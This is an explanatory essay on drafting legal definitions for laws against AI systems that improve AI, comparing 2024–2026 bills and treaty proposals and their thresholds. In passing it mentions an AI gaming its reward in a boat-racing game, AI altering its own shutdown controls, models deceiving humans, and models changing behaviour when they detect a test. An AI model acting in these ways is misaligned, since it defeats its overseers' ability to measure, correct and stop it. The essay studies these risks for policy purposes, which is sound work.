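# How to draft legal definitions of covered AI development, including "substantially involved" thresholds

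## How a law defines what it covers, and why AI that builds AI is hard to define

Every law that restricts an activity has a scope definition, which sets out the things, activities or persons the law applies to. This definition is especially important in laws about artificial intelligence (AI), because the term covers so much. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI. A legislator who wants to restrict only one of these needs a definition that excludes the others.

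AI that helps design other AI systems, or the chips that run them, is harder to define in law than most AI. A drafter must choose between exact numbers and general descriptions, and decide how much help from an AI is enough for the law to apply. Someone must also bear the burden of proving whether that threshold was met. These problems are not new to law, and the terms for discussing them predate AI.

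### Proxies, and two ways to miss

The standard teaching example comes from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who imagined a rule forbidding "vehicles" in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, toy cars and airplanes are debatable. Hart said the word has a settled core of meaning with a "penumbra" of doubtful cases around it.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, takes the example further. A ban on vehicles in a park is presumably meant to prevent some harm, such as injured pedestrians, bad air or noise. "Vehicle" is a proxy, something easy to recognise that the rule uses in place of that harm. How well the proxy works depends on which harm the rule's makers had in mind. If they only wanted to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, because it also bans electric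 cars. If they wanted to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because someone can carry a speaker in on foot. These faults are largely separate from ambiguity, since a perfectly clear rule can still cover the wrong things.

Hart's rule defines its target by broad class, a general description that also covers items nobody has listed, so people can still argue about whether it covers a drone. The alternative is exact specification, by a list of items or a fixed number. A park authority could ban "motor vehicles over 50 kilograms", which would be clear but would not cover a 49-kilogram electric motorbike. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer used the speed limit to explain why lawmakers accept this kind of error. A limit of 55 miles per hour stands in for "drive safely", although some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous. Drivers and police can apply the number without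 an argument, and that is often worth the mistakes.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off in the safety duties that a law might place on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Specific rules give certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. General principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. The paper recommends starting with mostly general principles while regulators still know little, and adding detail over time. One of its stated assumptions is that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. That seems reasonable for a company that knows the law applies to it and is unsure how much testing is enough, but less so for a company or graduate student unsure whether the law applies at all.

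How much over-inclusion or under-inclusion to accept depends on how much harm each would do. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this reasoning in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* to defend a ban on individuals owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a leading AI chip of 2024. If the limit is too low, a few people lose the chance to do interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies, on the book's premises. Someone who accepts those premises should prefer over-inclusion, but the same argument would also support a limit of seven chips or three, so a drafter can't use it to choose a number. Constitutions and courts also limit how far a legislature can err on the strict side.

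### What a legal definition has to do

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, collects those limits into six requirements, which he traces to European Union and US law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because the EU's principle of proportionality forbids measures that go further than their objective requires. It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve its purpose. It must also be precise and understandable. EU courts base both requirements on legal certainty, and US courts base them on the vagueness doctrine, under which a statute is invalid if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The last two requirements are good practice more than binding law. A definition should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have, and flexible enough to still work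 as technology advances.

Schuett then tested definitions of "AI" against the list, and they did badly. Many define AI as anything that does what would require intelligence in a person, which leaves the problem of defining "intelligence". Most of the definitions also cover game-playing programs, which need no regulation. Little seems to have improved since. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Wayne Law Review*, begins with the observation that few of the nations and international bodies trying to regulate AI can define it.

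He advises defining the source of the risk instead of AI itself. That source may be a technical approach (how developers make the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). The table gives his verdicts, which he calls subjective.

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
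| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

No column in the table passes the test for under-inclusion. Schuett's remedy is to combine elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", which joins an application to a technique. This makes a rule narrower and more precise, but also easier to avoid, because a system that lacks any one of the elements is not covered. A police force could avoid this rule by switching to a different training method.

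For very advanced AI, Schuett doubts that anyone can define general intelligence well enough for a statute, and suggests that lawmakers instead define capabilities that might lead to it. His example is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition is weak by the standards of his own checklist. It fits a chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself exactly, but it arguably misses the case that worries lawmakers, an AI that writes the training code for a successor model, because that AI is improving another system's performance.

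Still, a workable ban does need a trigger that people can observe before the disaster. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) that define AGI as whatever companies develop that "could lead to human extinction". The essay argues that such a rule cannot operate until the harm has happened and nobody is left to enforce it. That overstates the point, since "could lead to" describes a risk, and a risk exists before the harm. But the objection holds in practice, because a prosecutor would have to prove in court that a given system could end humanity, and experts disagree about that.

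The Institute for Law & AI offers a second checklist, written with AI models in mind. In 2025 a working group convened by California's governor circulated a draft report on AI policy, which listed three considerations for choosing a threshold: how early anyone can determine that a model meets it, whether they can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, asked for four more:

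- **Risk-tracking**: how closely the proxy follows the danger.
- **Resilience to circumvention**: how hard it is to game the proxy or evade it.
- **Clarity**: whether a company can predict that the law will apply to it, and how fast a regulator can clear up doubts.
- **Flexibility**: whether the proxy stays accurate over time, or is at least easy to update.

By their account, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) does well on the first three and less well on the last. Measures of a model's capabilities track risk more closely but are harder to define.

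Much of this overlaps with Schuett's list. The main addition is resilience to circumvention, which may matter most for AI because the companies in question are few, rich and technically able. *Lineage Entries*, commentaries on legal definitions of AI from the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital program, warn that a compute threshold may lead developers to optimise their models to fall below it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the working group's final text, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself as well as changing the number.

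### When a proxy stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* names what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. It borrows the idea from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would earn them by finishing the race. Instead, it scored higher by driving in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly and crashing into other boats. Legislators can make the same mistake, and the article gives several cases.

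The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set detailed royalty rules for devices that copy "digital musical recordings". The US Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, but they never did. The Act's definition of the phrase excluded recordings on any object that holds computer programs, which ruled out every computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the player. The court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate" the statute.

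That gap opened because technology changed, but the Soviet Union deliberately used a gap in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", and an object is not in orbit until it has gone round once. Soviet engineers developed a missile that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a full orbit, which let it approach the United States from a direction that American early-warning radar did not cover. The Soviets did not agree to wording that covered "fractional orbital" missiles until 1979.

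The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by contrast, was written too broadly. It is a crime under the Act to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Read literally, that covers sharing a password with a partner, or looking at social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors charged several people on similar readings before courts narrowed the terms.

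The article picked these cases because they failed, so they show how misspecification happens but give little evidence of how often. It recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and writing a rule's purpose into its text. On the last two, Weil and colleagues would have the statute name a competent body to update the definition on a fixed timetable, and limit that body with a purpose clause. The clause could, for example, confine updates to the most advanced models or those that "materially and substantially" increase a named risk. But courts use purpose to interpret unclear wording, so a purpose clause would probably not have fixed the recording Act, which clearly excluded hard drives.

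### Who has to prove it

Applying a legal definition to a case requires proof of the facts. Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, jury or agency, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Drafters also choose how convincing the evidence must be. Most civil cases in the United States use "preponderance of the evidence", which means a claim is more likely than not to be true. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a stricter standard, which courts require for some serious civil matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital. Criminal convictions require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

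Lawmakers often shift the burden of proof with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that applies automatically unless the affected party disproves it. US export controls include one for chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that chip factories start from a presumption that certain advanced chips belong to a controlled category, and that a November 2026 rule gave them fewer ways to rebut it when the chip's designer lacks official approval.

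The word "presumed" can have less effect than a drafter expects. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case shifts only the burden of producing evidence, unless a federal statute or another of the rules provides otherwise. Once a company produced some evidence that the law did not cover it, the government would still have to persuade the court that it did. A legislature that wants the company to bear the burden of persuasion should say so in the statute and specify the standard of proof. Legislatures have less room to shift the burden in criminal cases, because the US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A legislature may still require the accused to prove some defences.

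### The candidate wording and its five open questions

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing AI, such as writing code, running experiments or proposing designs. AI systems already do a growing share of this work at the leading laboratories. Lawmakers' main fear is recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, until progress outruns anyone's ability to check or stop it. Fear of losing control is already behind bills in the US and UK to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would outlaw self-improving AI until the federal government has safeguards in place, and would also create criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). In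 *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), Mark Brakel, policy director of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with disclosure, under a framework that would make companies report AI's role in developing new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

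Suppose, then, that a drafter writes a rule for "an AI system substantially involved in designing another AI system or a chip". The phrase is a candidate, with no known origin in a statute or bill, but it has relatives. Colorado's 2024 AI Act reaches people who "intentionally and substantially modify" an AI system, as MultiState notes in *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, and the November export rule applies to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. In Schuett's terms the candidate defines an application and attaches a quantity to it. It leaves five things open:

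1. Which system is covered?
2. What counts as designing?
3. How much involvement is substantial?
4. Who decides?
5. Who must prove it?

As written, the phrase covers the system that helps. A general coding model with millions of users would become a covered system as soon as one laboratory used it to build a new model, and the coding model's maker might never find out. The drafter may instead want to cover the new model, which could be the dangerous one, or the laboratory's conduct in using AI this way. The word "another" might also exclude the clearest case of self-improvement, because an AI that retrains itself has arguably not designed another system.

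"Designing", like "vehicle", has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of debatable ones. Choosing a model's architecture is in the core. Writing test questions, generating training data, grading a model's answers and fixing a fault in the computing cluster are debatable, and a laboratory can't train a good model without such work. "AI system" and "chip" include even simple systems and chips, so the wording covers a student who asks a chatbot to help build a spam filter and an engineer who uses machine learning to lay out a chip for a washing machine.

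"Substantially" is also ambiguous. The US Supreme Court observed in *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988) that "substantial" can mean either large in amount or true in the main, which are nearly contrary senses. A drafter who chooses the first sense must still say what to measure. Lines of code, hours of work saved and computing power used will give different results for the same project. An AI might write nine tenths of a model's code, all of it routine, but make its most important contribution through a single suggestion about the training method. A definition could instead depend on whether the new system would have existed without the AI's help. That test probably tracks the danger more closely, but the answer is much harder to establish.

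Somebody has to make that judgement. Weil and colleagues, writing about exemptions, list the main options: the company can attest to its own status, a third party can certify it, or a regulator can approve it. If the statute doesn't say who decides, each company will decide for itself until a dispute reaches a court. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a US handbook by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), argues that the job of settling what terms mean has moved towards legislatures since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, though the handbook suggests it can't, and a drafter who wants an expert body to define "substantially" should grant that power in the text. Definitions need this care because legislative staff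 often reuse them wholesale in laws with quite different goals, as the handbook also found.

The laboratory holds the evidence on all of this, in its code histories, usage logs and the memories of its staff. A regulator that bears the burden of persuasion needs those records to exist and needs a right to see them. If the developer bears the burden instead, it must prove that AI was not substantially involved, even though its engineers may consult an AI all day without anyone recording what it contributed. A law that left "substantially" undefined would therefore cover nearly every laboratory if developers bore the burden, and very few if the regulator did.

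## Proposals to ban AI from improving AI

Over the past two years, scientists, campaigners and legislators have drafted rules to stop AI systems from improving AI systems. They all fear recursive self-improvement, but their drafts share little wording. Some forbid an act, such as letting an AI improve another AI without permission. Others forbid a kind of system, such as one that outthinks people, and do not restrict the act itself. That choice accounts for much of the difference in what the drafts would cover, and qualifiers such as "major", "easily" and "approved" account for the rest.

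### The scientists' red line

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, called for a "red line" on AI improving AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a rule that AI systems should not be "able to" improve themselves or each other without "explicit human approval and assistance", but elsewhere uses "allowed to". The difference hardly matters in a campaign statement, but it would in a statute. A statute that said "able" would ban a capability, so a laboratory would break it by owning a model that could do AI research, even if nobody ever asked it to. If the statute said "allowed", it would ban conduct, and the laboratory would comply until it used the model for that research.

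The meaning of "approval" is the bigger gap. Clymer and colleagues observe that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". A research director might approve a year of automated experiments in one email, or an engineer might have to approve each code change before it runs. Both approvals are explicit and human, but only the engineer has much chance of noticing a problem. The red line also requires "assistance", which is unclear too. An AI that carried out an approved project entirely alone would cross the line, but a technician who restarted a crashed job might count as having assisted.

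The paper grew out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts, who tried to say when AI has taken over enough of the work to need new safeguards, not to define approval. By their test, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) "automate most internal research and engineering" at a laboratory when losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. This is a clever way to define "most" because it measures the AI's value rather than how much text it produces. But no laboratory will ever run that experiment, so the answer would always be an estimate, and the people best placed to make it would be those the rule restricts.

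A second threshold, with firmer numbers, covers agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Someone would still have to forecast all of this. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and that seems the right use for them. For day-to-day monitoring, they suggest things a company can count or ask about, such as how much code agents write and how helpful staff find the agents.

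### "Found systems" and major roles

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". As quoted in *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), the underlying rule forbids AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". Writing "trivial functions" would not count as a major role, nor would correcting typos with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A language model that trained itself by adjusting its own parameters would count.

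The critique predicts that any line between major and minor contributions will be either far too strict to put into practice or far too weak to be useful. Its example is a function that searches for good hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run. A programmer could fairly call this routine function trivial, yet its whole purpose is to make a model better. Many programmers also let an AI assistant write a new function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and nobody can say how much time the assistant must save before its role becomes major. Laboratories would fight any line a regulator drew, because the rule would hinder the research they exist to do.

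The same critic raised the objection online with the plan's authors. One replied that the policy was narrower than it looked because it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. The author thought this left most harmless software alone and affected only a very small part of all AI activity. The critic questioned this, asking whether the term covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, because an optimisation method called gradient descent finds the numbers these systems run on.

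The critic is right that the term "found system" excludes almost nothing that people now call AI. It covers every large language model and spam filter, and, read literally, it also covers the straight line that a spreadsheet fits through sales figures. The term does exclude handwritten programs, which helps, because otherwise a simple script that tunes a model's settings would count as an "AI improving an AI".

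The plan's author is also partly right. The rule restricts only one use of a found system, so people could still use ChatGPT to translate letters and plan holidays. Whether the restricted use is "a very small part" of AI activity depends on who is using AI. It is a small part of what the public does with AI but a large part of what the leading laboratories do with it, because AI now writes most of their code. At those laboratories, which the rule is meant for, "found" barely narrows it, so its scope depends almost entirely on "major role", the phrase the critic originally attacked.

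Neither of them noted that contrasting systems "found" by optimisation with code "written by humans" leaves out software that an AI writes. A language model's usefulness depends partly on its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. If a coding agent writes a better harness for another model, the combined system becomes more capable even though nobody has optimised any parameters and no human has written the code. A drafter who wants to use the idea of found systems should define the covered system to include the software around the model.

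### The Sanders-Casar bill

The American bills of September 2026 mostly begin by defining the dangerous system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released ahead of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The other is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

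"Match" is a surprising word in a definition of superintelligence, and the summary doesn't specify which humans the system has to match. If the comparison is with an average adult, companies arguably already sell models that qualify, since these models can write, code, translate and do mathematics at least as well as most people. The definition covers much less if the comparison is with the best expert in each field.

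The words "can easily be modified" are meant to prevent evasion. Without them, a company could train a very capable model, teach it to refuse certain tasks or remove its tools, and claim that the version it sells doesn't exhibit the forbidden abilities. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 similarly covered magazines that held more than ten rounds and any that someone could "readily" restore or convert to do so. A gunsmith can inspect a magazine and estimate how long the conversion would take, but nobody can reliably make such an estimate for an AI model, because even its developer often learns what a modification does only by trying it. "Easily" also depends on who is modifying the model, since extra training that is easy for a large laboratory may be beyond a university. And when a developer releases a model for anyone to download, the clause could make that developer responsible for what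 other people might turn it into. One solution would be to set a numerical limit on the effort, for example by covering any ability that someone could add with less than one per cent of the computing power used to train the original model.

Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, apparently with narrower wording. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". If these accounts are accurate, the sponsors dropped "match", so many existing models would no longer be at risk of being covered. Neither account mentions the clause on easy modification.

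Neither definition includes AI that improves AI. The nearest thing is a list of characteristics that might precede superintelligence, one of which is a system's ability to modify its own functions. News reports differ on what follows when a system has one of these characteristics. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The difference matters because the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, which today's chatbots have. The list is reasonable as a set of warning signs, but banning every system that has one of these characteristics would take most of the industry's products off the market.

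The bill's most clearly defined provision is a pause on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The pause would stop a laboratory from using AI to build its next giant model only because the laboratory could not build that model at all. It would not stop the laboratory from using AI to design models below the threshold.

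Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' summary. The bill had no number when it appeared, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act targets the activity more directly. According to Stan's account of a summary that Khanna shared in September 2026, it would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Once federal safeguards were in place, an agency could approve either activity, so the ban would eventually work as a licensing requirement. On 7 December, a California state senator proposed a temporary moratorium on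 self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

The part about shutdown controls is stronger because a company can list its controls, log every change to them and check who made each change. "Recursively self-improve" is much harder to apply. Like Schuett's definition of the term, it may miss a model that writes the training code for its successor, unless the law treats two versions of a product as one system. "Recursively" also suggests that the cycle must repeat, so a laboratory could argue that its first AI-built model is always lawful. And if "on their own" also applies to self-improvement, a single employee clicking "approve" may exempt the whole project from the ban.

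The agency would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If the final text names those four companies, they will know that the law applies to them, but it would not cover a fifth company that caught up or a new firm started by a few of their former researchers.

### The Sobel bill and "to a substantial extent"

The most detailed draft is British: the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Labour member of Parliament Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that it is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day of its introduction that the government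 would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. ControlAI published this text before Sobel introduced the bill, but Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same words from the introduced version. The definition does not mention how intelligent the system is, so it might cover a specialised hacking system but exclude one that outperformed every living mathematician.

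An earlier proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a prosecutor would have had to prove all three capabilities, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle the last one. The newer wording is better in that respect.

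The draft covers AI that improves AI separately, through a list of "precursors" to superintelligence. The minister responsible must designate "automated AI research and development" as a precursor, defined as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent". No other draft comes as close to the candidate phrase "substantially involved". The draft also lists what counts as research, a question the candidate phrase leaves open. The listed activities include choosing hypotheses and training methods, generating training data, designing reward mechanisms, running whole engineering workflows, and designing, testing or manufacturing hardware intended mainly for AI.

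"To a substantial extent" is not defined, but "material autonomy" is. It requires that the AI determined or materially influenced the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and that no natural person specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". This largely fixes the red line's problem with approval, because a human being must give the approval beforehand and a single approval can't cover a whole year's research.

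It also creates a loophole. Suppose a laboratory's agents propose a research plan every Monday and a manager signs it without reading it. A natural person has approved each stage in advance, so the agents lack material autonomy, and the law doesn't apply even if they do 99 per cent of the work. The drafters addressed this problem elsewhere in the bill, in a list of dangerous skills such as cyberattack, where an AI acts "independently" if the human's part in what it does is "nominal or perfunctory". But that provision applies only to the section on skills. Copying it into the section on automated research would take one sentence and close the most obvious loophole in the definition.

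A second weakness is the word "objective". The draft makes it a crime to engage intentionally in activities that fall within the description of a precursor, but it describes this precursor as the objective of enabling AI to do the research. A laboratory could argue that its objective was a better model and that automation was only the means. A prosecutor would reply that the listed activities are themselves the offence. The text supports both readings, which makes it too ambiguous for an offence that carries up to life in prison for an individual and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Some cross-references are also wrong. The definition of material autonomy refers to its own subsection when it must mean the previous one. A court would probably interpret the reference as intended, but a drafter who borrows the wording should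 correct it.

### A treaty that restricts the research itself

All the wording so far that targets AI research requires separating the AI's contribution from the humans'. A law can avoid that by restricting the research no matter who does it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would do this. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that has long argued that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction.

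The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the number in the Sanders-Casar bill. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A developer could train another model with either amount of computation during the American pause but not under the treaty.

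Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model and because, in their view, setting the limit too high would be catastrophic. They concede that the limit would become looser over time, since better algorithms and data let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. This is the main reason the treaty also restricts research. It prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify.

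They call these restrictions "narrowly targeted", which is hard to accept for the first kind, because a training algorithm that makes a translation model cheaper to build also makes a superintelligence cheaper to build. A related treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website suggests how much such a restriction might cover. It defines the "methods used to create frontier models" to include architectures, data curation, training algorithms and other training methods, and adds that new methods may appear in future. It excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. This clear boundary makes the definition easier to apply, but it also excludes improvements to a model's harness, much as "found systems" does.

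Authorities can review borderline training runs, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, before they begin and then monitor them, instead of simply allowing or banning them. Research is harder to classify this way because it has no comparable numerical measure. It is also harder to detect, since inspectors can count chips but people can develop ideas without them. The proposal therefore relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

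An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. The parties could change the thresholds after it took effect, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say so that changes can be made quickly. The website's draft goes further and allows the scope of "dangerous AI activities" to expand through the work of the treaty's agency. This would help the rules keep up with AI development, but a country could later be bound by terms very different from those it signed.

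### Three cases

Applying the drafts to the same three cases makes their differences easier to see. In the first case, a student has a chatbot write most of a spam filter. In the second, engineers at a leading laboratory have a coding model write most of the training code for their next large model and approve each change before it runs. In the third, the laboratory's agents choose and run a month of experiments for that model, after a director has approved only the goal and the budget. The table assumes the new model takes more than 10^25 operations to train.

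| Would the draft cover it? | Student's spam filter | Supervised coding | Month of agent-run experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' red line | No | No | Probably, for lack of human assistance |
| "Major role" rule of 2024 | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar pause | No | Yes, because of the model's size | Yes, because of the model's size |
| Khanna's planned ban | No | Probably not | Possibly, if a successor counts as the same model |
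| ControlAI's draft of the Sobel bill | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Treaty draft | No | Yes, with or without AI | Yes, with or without AI |

Supervised coding matters most here because it is close to how laboratories already work. A rule that exempts it would allow most of today's automation and aim to stop the next step, while one that covers it would force every leading laboratory to change how it works as soon as the law took effect. Either policy could be sensible, but a legislature should know which it is voting for, and the phrase "major role" doesn't make that clear.

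### Whether a ban can name the disaster

Several of these drafts define superintelligence by what it could do to the world. The Sanders-Casar bill refers to the disempowerment of humanity, and the website's treaty draft refers to an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's essay, objects that nobody can enforce such a definition before the harm occurs. It argues that nuclear arms control succeeded by controlling specific precursors, such as test explosions, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It proposes that a ban on advanced AI do the same with capabilities such as autonomous replication or systematic deception.

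The comparison with nuclear and missile controls is looser than it looks. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement, so none of them is a simple ban. They are also physical measurements. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but measuring "systematic deception" requires a test, an agreed score and a model whose behavior doesn't change when it detects the test. Regulating precursors is still good advice, but it doesn't make AI as easy to measure as plutonium or uranium.

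Readers who replied to the essay also doubted that anyone was proposing what it attacked. Most proposals they knew of relied on limiting chips or training compute. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and said the essay was aimed at the language of campaigners, who often can't answer when a legislator asks what they would prohibit.

The 2026 drafts support the readers' view. Each one that defines the disaster it aims to prevent also includes something that an official can check sooner. The Sanders-Casar bill uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website provides that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, so the authorities do not have to prove what the finished system could have done. ControlAI's draft lets a minister suspend an activity on a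 reasonable belief that someone is breaking the law and that the activity creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The minister can also issue an emergency direction, for up to six months at a time, to a developer who has broken no rule. In these drafts, the outcome definition mostly states the law's purpose, and enforcement relies on other provisions.

One reader compared "ban AGI" with "ban assault weapons", a slogan that became a detailed statute in 1994. That law identified weapons by make and model or by listed features. The reader suggested that campaigners might therefore keep the slogan and leave the details to others. The lawyer answered that the details made the law usable, and that advocates need to have some ready.

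Another reader blamed the law's details. The law was supposed to reduce gun deaths, but many of the listed features concerned how a rifle looked, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The reader gave no figures on gun deaths, so this doesn't show that the law failed, but the listed features do look like a poor proxy for danger. The share of a model's code that an AI wrote could easily become another poor proxy, because anyone can count it and a company can reduce it without making its model any safer.

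### The case for broad wording

The lawyer who wanted precise definitions also supplied much of the best argument for broad wording. When a company receives a new rule, its lawyers look for a way around it. Multinational companies routinely avoid tax this way, going right up to the legal limit and keeping audited books to prove they never crossed it. A tax that companies mostly avoid still raises some money, but a ban on superintelligence that works 80 per cent of the time has failed if one successful attempt to build it is enough to cause the disaster. The lawyer concluded that a ban needs tighter definitions, but a company's lawyers can also use an exact definition to see where the limit is and design a project around it.

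Broad wording also suits a danger that nobody fully understands. A list of forbidden methods can include only those that people have thought of, and AI researchers work to find new ones. One reader therefore suggested a long list followed by a general rule that also forbids any new way to build a superintelligence. Another would start with a definition that is too broad and narrow it as knowledge improves, which is the right order for anyone who believes that a lax rule could be fatal.

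A lawyer working in Tokyo offered Japanese tax practice as an answer to businesses that will say they can't plan around vague rules. According to the lawyer, the tax authority deliberately draws ambiguous lines and penalises companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its aim. It also publishes answers to companies' questions and stands by them unless someone uses them in bad faith. Companies therefore get a good deal of guidance without learning where the loopholes are. This depends on honest, competent officials, and the lawyer admitted that elsewhere it could lead to corruption.

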